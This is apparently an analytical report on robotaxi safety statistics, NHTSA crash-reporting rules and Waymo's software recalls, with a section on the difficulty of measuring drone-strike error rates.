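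Critics also object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, looking at a phone or driving old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that comparing such drivers with a new car full of sensors mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars built from 2018 to 2021 and 92 percent fewer than those of all ages, so old cars explain very little of the gap.

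Drunk drivers explain some of the gap between Waymo's serious-injury rate and that of human drivers, but not most of it. About 30 percent of American road deaths in 2024 involved a drunk driver, according to figures Potter quotes in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. If serious injuries follow the same pattern, a benchmark of sober drivers would be roughly a third lower, and Waymo's rate would still be far below it. Comparing Waymo with sober drivers who are also careful and attentive is harder, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

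Robotaxis also travel empty much of the time, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. In California, nearly half of Waymo's miles now carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). This makes the injury figures look better, but it can't explain the same 82 percent reduction in the airbag figures, because a Waymo's airbags deploy even when the seats are empty.

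### The insurers' own count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study began with 1,692 reports that operators of automated cars had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing the many duplicates, as well as events on private land or with a person driving, left 736 crashes.

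Most of the crashes were trivial. Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper. To make the crash counts comparable, the researchers read every account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and belonged to a well-known company. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent of the crashes, including 64 involving driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles.

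| Measure | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All crashes worth reporting to police | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% fewer |
| Running into the car ahead | 91% fewer |
| Being hit from behind | 40% fewer, possibly by chance |
| Crashes with cyclists | 19% more, but based on three crashes |

The institute's 68 percent includes crashes that only damaged property, so it is not directly comparable with Waymo's 82 percent. On injuries, the two analyses differ by one percentage point. Waymo (2025) had stopped displaying police-reported crashes on its website, explaining that Californians underreport minor ones, though anyone can still download the figures. The institute's work suggests that this measure also favors Waymo, but by a smaller margin.

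Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 percent higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there in about half a million miles, too few for a meaningful comparison.

Teoh and colleagues made their judgements independently, but Waymo supplied both the crash descriptions and the mileage they used. No other robotaxi company published enough mileage to be included. They also warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe".

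### How many miles would prove a low death rate?

Deaths are so rare that 271 million miles are too few to show whether robotaxis cause fewer of them than human drivers do. Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at random, at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. A record of no fatal crashes in *n* miles therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above about 3/*n*.

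For 271.3 million miles, 3/*n* is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The American average was 1.10 in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), and Potter gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026. So even if no Waymo had ever been in a fatal crash, this mileage would only just be enough to show that Waymo's cars do no worse than the 2025 average.

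Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, which gave a required distance of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover it. They concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars. Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, mainly by carrying passengers.

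But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies, and every death increases the distance required.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 465 million |
| 2 | 617 million |
| 3 | 760 million |

By June 2026, Waymos had been involved in two fatal crashes in these cities, apparently without being at fault in either. For a comparison that includes such crashes, the institute's data are better than the national death rate, which includes freeways and counts each death once, even if three vehicles were involved. On the streets the institute studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymos would have been in about six. If their true rate were the same as human drivers', the chance of two or fewer would be only about 6 percent.

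This is encouraging but falls just short of the usual standard of proof, and the figure for human drivers comes from earlier years and a somewhat different mix of streets. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because they are far more common than deaths.

### Counting only the crashes a car caused

Crash totals seem an unfair measure of robotaxis because they include crashes in which the robotaxi was hit while waiting at a red light. The newsletter Understanding AI has sorted Waymo's worst crashes by who was responsible. Its article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and someone ran into it from another direction in 24. Fault was mixed or unclear in four,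 and the other two involved no contact with the Waymo. An earlier article, *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, found that one of 38 crashes was clearly Waymo's fault and three more may have been.

These counts help to explain Waymo's record, but comparing them with human crash rates can mislead. The institute's researchers judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. The human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles also includes crashes the driver didn't cause, so comparing the two makes Waymo's reduction seem larger, at 95 percent. An average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, and if one of them is to blame each time, the comparable human rate should be about 2.3. Waymo still does very well on that basis, with a reduction of 91 percent.

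Whether analysts count every crash involving a Waymo or only those it caused matters more for deaths. If nobody has died in a crash that a Waymo caused, the 3/*n* rule applies. At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo probably passed the 294 million miles in the table during August. An analyst who counts all deaths in crashes involving a Waymo would still have to wait until it reached 617 million. Counting only crashes that Waymo caused also usually means relying on the company's own account of what happened.

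Fault is especially hard to assign when a car causes harm by stopping. On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't approved to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it safely, but after more than two minutes an SUV swerved into the next lane and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves this crash out because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo. Police records don't list untouched vehicles either, so the exclusion is consistent, but it means the comparison misses one of the main ways a cautious robotaxi can hurt people.

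### Which software drove those miles?

Waymo drove its 271.3 million miles with many versions of its software, and the current version has driven only some of them. Suppose a company's older versions had 0.5 injury crashes per million miles over 200 million miles, and a faulty new version has 3 per million over its first 10 million. The combined rate is about 0.6 per million, which still looks excellent even though the new version has injury crashes at six times the old rate.

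Judging each software version separately leaves too few miles to assess it. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark. By the 3/*n* rule, a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was better than human drivers. Waymo's whole fleet needs nearly four weeks to drive that far, and by then engineers may have replaced the software. Showing that a single version had a lower death rate would take the fleet more than a year, with no deaths and no software updates.

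Waymo defends pooling on the grounds that its fleet has grown so fast that recent miles make up most of the total. Successive editions of its figures also allow a rough check. In Phoenix, its injury-crash rate was 0.58 per million miles over the 68.6 million miles to December 2025, and 0.56 over the 92.1 million miles to June 2026. That implies about 12 injury crashes in the 23.5 million miles added between those dates, or 0.5 per million, so the newer software did at least as well there as the older versions.

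Part of the reported fall in Waymo's crash rate comes from a change in reporting rules. The Los Angeles Times reports that the rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, but in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report the most trivial contacts.

### Tesla's three million miles

Tesla's robotaxi record is about a hundredth the size of Waymo's. Between 22 January and 18 October 2026, its cars drove about 3.1 million miles without a supervisor on board, and two-thirds of those miles were in Austin. Tesla reported no injuries or airbag deployments. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*.

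Zero injuries in 3.1 million miles gives an upper limit of just under one injury crash per million miles. Tesla estimates the rate for human drivers at about 2.9. If the reports are complete, even this short record is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do under those conditions. It is too short to show whether they match Waymo, whose rate of 0.67 would produce no injuries over that distance about one time in eight. It also provides almost no evidence about serious injuries, since human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over the same distance.

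Those conditions were easy. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* describes a service on low-speed streets and in parking lots, where the median speed before a reported crash was 1 mph. Tesla's total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor aboard, and it also excludes test cars that have a steering wheel and a human driver. Two of those test cars were in crashes with minor injuries in September 2026, and Tesla blacked out its descriptions of both crashes.

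An earlier and much worse figure for Tesla is also unreliable. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) reports nine crashes in about 500,000 miles during 2025, all with a monitor on board, and compares them with a human rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. That human rate counts each crash once, however many vehicles were involved; the rate for an individual driver is closer to one every 300,000 miles. The nine also include incidents that few people would report to the police. If only 22 percent were serious enough to report, as the institute found, Tesla had about two comparable crashes, which is close to the rate for an individual driver. The true share may be higher, because all nine happened after NHTSA raised its reporting threshold.

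On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't say whether the total included supervised driving. It probably did, since the unsupervised total had been only 3.1 million miles six weeks earlier.

### When the whole fleet stops at once

All these calculations assume that crashes happen independently. This is reasonable when somebody rear-ends a car in Phoenix, because that doesn't affect the chance of a crash in Atlanta. It doesn't hold for common-cause failures, in which several systems fail for the same reason.

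On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation blacked out a large part of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymos stopped at junctions across the city and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for replies.

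A check that works well for one car can fail when a thousand cars need it at once. If each of 1,000 cars needs a minute of help every 100 minutes, ten people can just about handle the average load, and 20 can handle it comfortably. But if a blackout leaves every car needing help at the same time, those 20 people need 50 minutes to clear the queue.

Something similar, and apparently more dangerous, happened in Wuhan, China, in early April 2026. Robotaxis run by Apollo Go, part of the technology company Baidu, stopped all over the city, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have resulted. Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles by February, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. Even ten crashes would add less than 0.1 per million miles to the average, so the rate would barely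 reflect the event anyway.

A flaw can also affect many cars without causing a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because a software flaw could cause them to drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In Austin, the cars did this at least 19 times in a few months, according to HotNews.ro's *Waymo, divizia de mașini autonome a Google, anchetată în urma unui accident*. Waymo says none of these incidents led to a collision, so they don't count toward its crash rate. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that summary dashboards can make such unusual cases seem less important, according to Infobae.

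Exposure to fleet-wide failures should be measured in time, not miles. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020. If it has had no fleet-wide disaster in about six years, the upper limit on the rate from the 3/*n* rule is still one every two years. Adding cars increases the miles driven but doesn't lower this limit, and it makes a shared flaw more harmful.

A flaw that seriously injured 100 people in one day, once every ten years, would average 0.05 serious injuries per million miles in a fleet driving 200 million miles a year. That is well below the human drivers' rate of 0.21 but more than four times Waymo's current rate, and in nine years out of ten there would be no sign of the flaw. Waymo's record, though strong evidence about ordinary crashes, is therefore weak evidence about rare failures that injure many people at once.

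### Why drones have no comparable rate

To calculate how often drone crews attack the wrong people, an analyst would need to know how many strikes the crews carried out, how many of those were mistakes, and how often crews considered a strike and correctly held fire. Armed forces only occasionally publish the number of strikes, and their published counts of mistakes are incomplete. They don't publish how often crews correctly held fire, or near misses, such as a crew that was about to fire when a child appeared.

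The missing refusals matter because the error rate per strike doesn't show how selective a crew was. A crew that examines 1,000 vehicles, attacks ten and gets one wrong has been very selective, but it has the same error rate as a crew that attacks all ten vehicles it examines and gets one wrong.

In a rare disclosure in 2016, the US government counted 473 counterterrorism strikes outside war zones from 2009 to 2015, most of them by drones, and estimated that they had killed 64 to 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, working from local and press reports, estimated 380 to 801 civilian deaths. In 2021, Airwars estimated that at least 91,340 American air strikes since September 2001, by all kinds of aircraft, had killed between 22,679 and 48,308 civilians.

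Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017), a New York Times Magazine investigation, whether or not anyone had complained about the strikes. One in five strikes had killed civilians, 31 times the share that the American-led coalition acknowledged.

| Source | Strikes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 473, mostly by drones | 0.14 to 0.25 civilian deaths per strike |
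| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | The same campaigns | 0.8 to 1.7 civilian deaths per strike |
| Airwars | At least 91,340, all aircraft | 0.25 to 0.53 civilian deaths per strike |
| Khan and Gopal | 103, all aircraft | 20% of strikes killed a civilian |

The first two rows describe the same campaigns but differ by a factor of about six. Much of the gap comes from disagreement over which of the dead were civilians. The government had unreleased intelligence, while the Bureau had witnesses whom officials often didn't interview. None of the figures is a rate of misidentification, because none separates wrong targets from bystanders who died in attacks on the right ones.

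Khan's 2021 investigation covered more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, obtained by the New York Times. In these files, the military attributed only 4 percent of cases to misidentification. Among the incidents whose sites the Times visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. For Afghanistan, CNA had attributed about half of casualties to misidentification. The figures come from different wars and samples, but their range also suggests that the results depend heavily on who reviews the files. The assessments cover only cases in which somebody reported harm, so they can't show how many strikes went right.

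### Are drones more accurate than jets?

The case for armed drones is that they give their crews more time to decide. A fighter jet may have only a few minutes over its target before it runs short of fuel, and its pilot may be under fire. A drone can circle for most of a day while its crew learns who lives in a house, waits for a suspect to drive away from other people and consults a lawyer. Drones also carry small missiles and have no crew on board who could be killed. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that if drones protect their crews without making attacks less just or less accurate, armed forces have a duty to use them.

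The best-known comparison of drones and manned aircraft is by Larry Lewis of CNA, who studied classified records of air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by manned aircraft, and made the result public in 2013. In an article with Sarah Holewinski, then head of the campaign group CIVIC, he argued that drone crews needed better training in avoiding civilian casualties.

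This is the only direct comparison with a proper denominator, but it covers one year of one war and nobody outside the military can check it. Drones and jets may have had different jobs, with drones more often attacking people in villages and jets more often supporting troops in open country. Drones also tend to stay and film the aftermath, so their crews may have discovered more of the harm they did. These differences could explain part of the tenfold gap, but probably not all of it.

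Judging by the figures from Pakistan, the rules for using a drone matter more than the aircraft itself. The Bureau counted 54 American drone strikes there in 2009, which killed 100 to 210 civilians. In 2013, it counted 27 strikes and at most four civilian deaths. The drones were much the same in both years, but by 2013 the United States had tightened its rules and the CIA was attacking fewer targets. Strikes that follow long surveillance can evidently kill very few civilians, even though such surveillance failed in Kabul.

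The rate of serious drone accidents is well measured. The US Air Force counts "Class A" accidents, those that kill someone, destroy the aircraft or cause very expensive damage, per 100,000 flight hours. *When Drones Fall From the Sky* (Washington Post, 2014) reported that the Predator had 13.7 such accidents per 100,000 hours in its first dozen years, and 4.79 after 2009. The newer Reaper had 3.17, compared with 1.96 for the F-16 fighter. These rates are useful for judging the danger to people who live under flight paths, but they don't measure how well crews can tell an aid worker from a bomber.

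### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose software that scans traffic detects 99 percent of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If one vehicle in 1,000 is hostile, the results for 100,000 vehicles would be as follows.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged vehicles are hostile, or about 9 percent. If a crew attacked every vehicle the software flagged, ten out of eleven strikes would hit harmless people. This happens without any malfunction, because harmless vehicles are so common that even a small error rate produces many more false alarms than correct ones.

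Better detection barely helps, because even if the software caught every hostile vehicle, only 9 percent of the vehicles it flagged would be hostile. Cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 harmless vehicles would raise that share to 50 percent. Intelligence that narrows the search to a group in which one vehicle in ten is hostile helps even more, raising the share to about 92 percent with the original software. The tip about a white Corolla in Kabul narrowed the search far less.

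A second check with the same accuracy would raise the share from 9 to 91 percent, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's errors.

The same arithmetic complicates the argument for long surveillance. Suppose a watcher assesses a harmless driver every five minutes and has a 1 percent chance each time of seeing something suspicious. Over eight hours, the watcher makes 96 assessments and has a 62 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

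## How are self-driving crashes reported, and do the repairs hold?

The insurers' study of robotaxi crashes started from robotaxi companies' reports about their own cars. NHTSA collects these reports under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The agency wanted them for early warning of defects rather than for statistics, which explains much of what they leave out.

### What companies must report

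The order applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it, of which there were 106 in March 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Incident Reporting* (2026). These companies make driver-assistance (Level 2) systems, or make or operate automated driving systems. Car owners and independent dealers don't have to report.

A company must report a crash only if it happened on a public road in the United States and the system was on during the crash or at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Without the 30-second window, the data would omit crashes in which the driver grabbed the wheel just before impact.

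The order defines "crash" broadly. It includes another vehicle's collision that the automated car didn't touch, if the car's steering, braking or acceleration contributed to it or allegedly did. The crash behind the Waymo that stopped near the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore count.

The duty to report begins when the company receives "notice" of the crash. A news article, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company hasn't checked whether it is true.

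| What happened | Automated driving system | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage probably above $1,000, or any damage if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
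| Another vehicle hit the car and did minor damage | No report | No report |

If the company later learns something important about the injuries, the damage or how the crash happened, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month.

NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, without the exact crash date or the full vehicle identification number. Companies can ask it to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Readers need all three to find a cause, because without them they can't tell whether two crashes involved the same software or what the car did before either one.

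Companies don't have to state how many cars they run or how far they drive, so the reports alone can't produce a crash rate. When commenters asked for mileage in 2026, NHTSA refused because it does not intend its reporting order as a scorecard. It also refused to require independent verification, which its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) says would delay the reports. The agency compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, but an omission like Cruise's in 2023 can still go unnoticed for a while.

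### The 2025 cuts and the missing permanent rule

NHTSA's latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies no longer have to report the most serious crashes within one day or send an update within ten. They also no longer have to report every crash of an automated driving system, however slight, or file a confirmation in months when they have nothing to report. NHTSA also dropped the requirement for most duplicate reports of the same crash.

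NHTSA had a good argument for dropping the one-day reporting deadline. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that companies had to keep staff available at weekends, while NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash.

The change to towing is harder to defend. Carmakers no longer have to report a crash in which a car on driver assistance hits a barrier and needs towing, but no airbag deploys and no one goes to hospital. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) singled out this exemption and called the amendment a missed opportunity to deal with underreporting.

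NHTSA estimates that the order now requires 19,208 hours of work a year from companies, down from 31,319. The labour is worth about $2.4 million, or roughly $23,000 per company.

The order's legal basis is less secure than it appears. American agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, to collect information from the public, and nobody is obliged to answer a federal request that lacks a valid approval number. The order's last approval dated from March 2023 and ran for three years. In March 2026 NHTSA sought comments on an "extension", but by late May it was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed.

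NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. It is unclear whether the budget office has approved the renewal, but companies have continued to report crashes. NHTSA has published crash data up to mid-May 2026, and Waymo filed a report on its October crash in Atlanta.

A permanent rule would remove this uncertainty. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* reported that the agency intended to propose one in November 2025. In May 2026 it was still planning to do so. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists new proposals on tyres and on lamps for automated cars but none on crash reporting. Until then, an administration that disliked the order could withdraw it fairly easily. Consumer Reports cites a Reuters story that one of Donald Trump's transition teams had recommended withdrawing it before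 he took office.

### Too many reports, or too few?

Carmakers consider the order too demanding. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), their American trade association, told NHTSA that Level 2 systems were available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year. A company must look into every crash it hears about to decide whether it is reportable. Under an older rule, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices of deaths, injuries and damage each year from 2018 to 2022. NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report excludes the time spent checking crashes that turn out not to be reportable.

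That is a fair criticism of the estimate, but the association goes much further and wants to end reporting for Level 2 cars altogether. It argues that the driver remains in control and that NHTSA would still have owners' complaints and the reports required by the older rule. But companies file those reports only quarterly, include deaths only when someone alleges a defect, and don't identify which cars had driver assistance. NHTSA would find it very hard to use them to spot a pattern like the Autopilot crashes.

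The association also wants to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds. With a five-second window, Tesla might not have had to report 12 of the 55 crashes studied in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation in which the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering. Such crashes are among those a regulator most needs to know about.

Consumer Reports (2026) has the opposite complaint. It supports the order but argues that the "notice" rule lets companies avoid learning about crashes. Its best example is Ford, whose BlueCruise driver assistance was involved in two fatal crashes. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not set up the data link to send crash information. It learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after the crash, and of a crash in Philadelphia from a call by NTSB investigators a month after it happened.

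The rule therefore favors manufacturers that don't monitor their cars closely, because they have to report fewer crashes and look better in the published data. Consumer Reports proposes requiring any company able to receive crash data to find and report crashes. NHTSA kept the existing definition, pointing out that it covers information from any source. Companies therefore can't ignore complaints, but they don't have to look for crashes nobody complains about.

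Consumer Reports also claims that many companies have "drastically underreported" crashes. The Ford case makes this plausible, but nobody knows the scale because nobody has a count of the unreported crashes.

### Finding out why

Under the order, a company reports a crash to NHTSA in its own words. Finding out why the crash happened requires an investigation, and two US bodies conduct these for different purposes.

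| | Crash report | Defect investigation | Safety board investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The company, for NHTSA | NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation | The NTSB |
| Main question | What happened? | Does the vehicle have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk? | What was the probable cause, and how can others prevent a repeat? |
| What the agency can compel | A report | Answers, documents and, in the end, a recall | Evidence, but not compliance with its recommendations |

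A defect investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA sends the company written questions. If the problem looks serious, the agency upgrades the case to an engineering analysis and can then demand a recall. Companies usually act before the agency demands one. A company that recalls a product files a report naming the affected vehicles, the defect and the remedy, which is now often a software update. If the problem continues after the recall, NHTSA can open a recall query, as it did with Autopilot.

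The NTSB can examine matters outside the vehicle, such as a company's management or a state's oversight. However, its recommendations are not binding, and Tesla never officially responded to the ones it made after the first Florida trailer crash.

Both bodies can look into events that caused no crash, but the Standing General Order doesn't cover them. In 2026, NHTSA rejected a proposal to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. In 2025, Waymo's cars had been involved in events that the order doesn't cover.

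### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars generally did so until the company issued a new software version dated 20 August 2025. Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from holding up buses and other "priority vehicles". The new version changed how they predicted what other road users would do next. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The combination endangered children, although neither the feature nor the new prediction method was an obvious danger on its own.

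Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case, on 22 September. The car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. NHTSA found out from the news, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. It opened an investigation on 17 October, and *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. The order didn't require Waymo to report the violations because the cars hadn't hit anyone. It did require a report three months later, when a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica.

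Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October the company decided to issue a fix before its next regular release, and between 5 and 17 November it installed the corrected software in every affected car.

By then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the district counted at least five violations after Waymo had assured it of a fix. The district's letter dates from November, so some of the cars involved may still have been waiting for the update.

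Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations office, asked Waymo whether it had suspended service at those times and whether it planned a recall. NHTSA sent Waymo a formal list of questions on 3 December. Two days later, Waymo announced a recall and said the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

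Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 cars on 10 December, 23 days after it had finished updating them. It updated every car in 12 days, whereas Tesla still had more than 20,000 cars to update two years after the Autopilot recall. This speed is an advantage of a company-owned fleet, but it doesn't show that the update works.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

On 19 December a Waymo in Austin slowed but did not stop as an adult and a child crossed the road to a school bus. It was one of at least 22 violations that the district's bus cameras had recorded that school year, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. Children were visible in seven of the videos.

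The next known case occurred at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the Waymo drove past.

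Five human drivers passed the same bus, four before the Waymo and one behind it. Waymo considered how often people do this when it decided on the recall. The comparison with human drivers is relevant to how dangerous the cars are, but not to whether the repair worked.

The December recall addressed software that stopped cars correctly but then wrongly let them drive on. In January, the software stopped the car and sent a request for help, and a person answered it incorrectly. Parents in Austin saw the same violation again, but its cause was at least partly new, and correcting the August fault would not have prevented it.

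The design of the question deserves as much attention as the worker's mistake. The wrong "no" sent the car past children boarding a bus, when a mistaken "yes" would only have delayed an empty car by a minute. Because one error was so much more dangerous than the other, the car could have waited until the stop arms folded or sent the question to a second person. The NTSB hasn't published how clearly the car's sensors had detected the arms and has not yet determined a probable cause.

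### Most incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as writing that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Without it, "a majority" is hard to interpret, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 40 in the next nine months of school, two-thirds would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number would have fallen from ten to between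 four and five. The finding establishes that the violations continued, which is enough to justify the query, but not that the update made no difference.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, since the period includes the end of one school year and the start of another. But citations are a poor measure of violations. Waymo's recall report listed 12 citations up to mid-November 2025, by which time Austin's schools alone had documented 19 violations, and the first known case led to no citation. Footage from the bus cameras and Waymo's own monitoring data would be better evidence.

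### Floods, construction sites and smoke

Waymo recalled its software twice more in the first half of 2026. Its filings with NHTSA allow a comparison.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Closed freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of recall | December 2025 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Cars | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Affected software | Versions from an 11-week period | From March 2022 | From March 2022 |
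| What cars could do | Stop for a bus, then pass it too early | Slow down, then drive into standing water on faster roads | Enter the zone and continue at speed |
| First response | Software update | Limits on where cars drive | No freeway driving |

An update introduced the school-bus fault. Judging by the dates, the other two were gaps that had been in the software for years. Waymo's cars may have encountered too few floods and freeway closures to reveal them, which is consistent with the company's good average record.

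Waymo robotaxis entered highway construction zones at least 13 times, including six times in Phoenix in April and seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The Bay Area errors look like a common-cause failure because all seven happened on the same day.

Waymo said the software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first explanation resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases a sensible goal, such as keeping out of a bus's way, outweighed a more important one. The November update changed the ranking of goals for school buses but did not prevent a similar conflict on freeways six months later. Repairing every such conflict in advance would be difficult, because a car that gives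 way to every possible danger will keep stopping in the road, which is also dangerous.

Restricting where the cars drive is a cruder remedy, but it prevents more kinds of error. Once Waymo had taken its cars off freeways, they couldn't enter a closed construction zone there or make any other freeway error, including ones nobody had discovered. According to NHTSA's recall file, the company began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. For school buses, the equivalent would have been to pause driving at school travel times, as Austin requested. A Waymo drove past a school bus at 7:55 on a January morning, so the company evidently wasn't pausing at those times then.

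Smoke is a problem for the whole industry. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other emergency services. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Cones also mark construction zones, and flashing lights mark a stopped school bus. A car that had learned that people use such signals to keep traffic away should cope with all three settings. The letter is some evidence that driverless cars had not learned this, but it covers several companies, and some of the incidents may predate Waymo's June update.

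### Reporting rules in other countries

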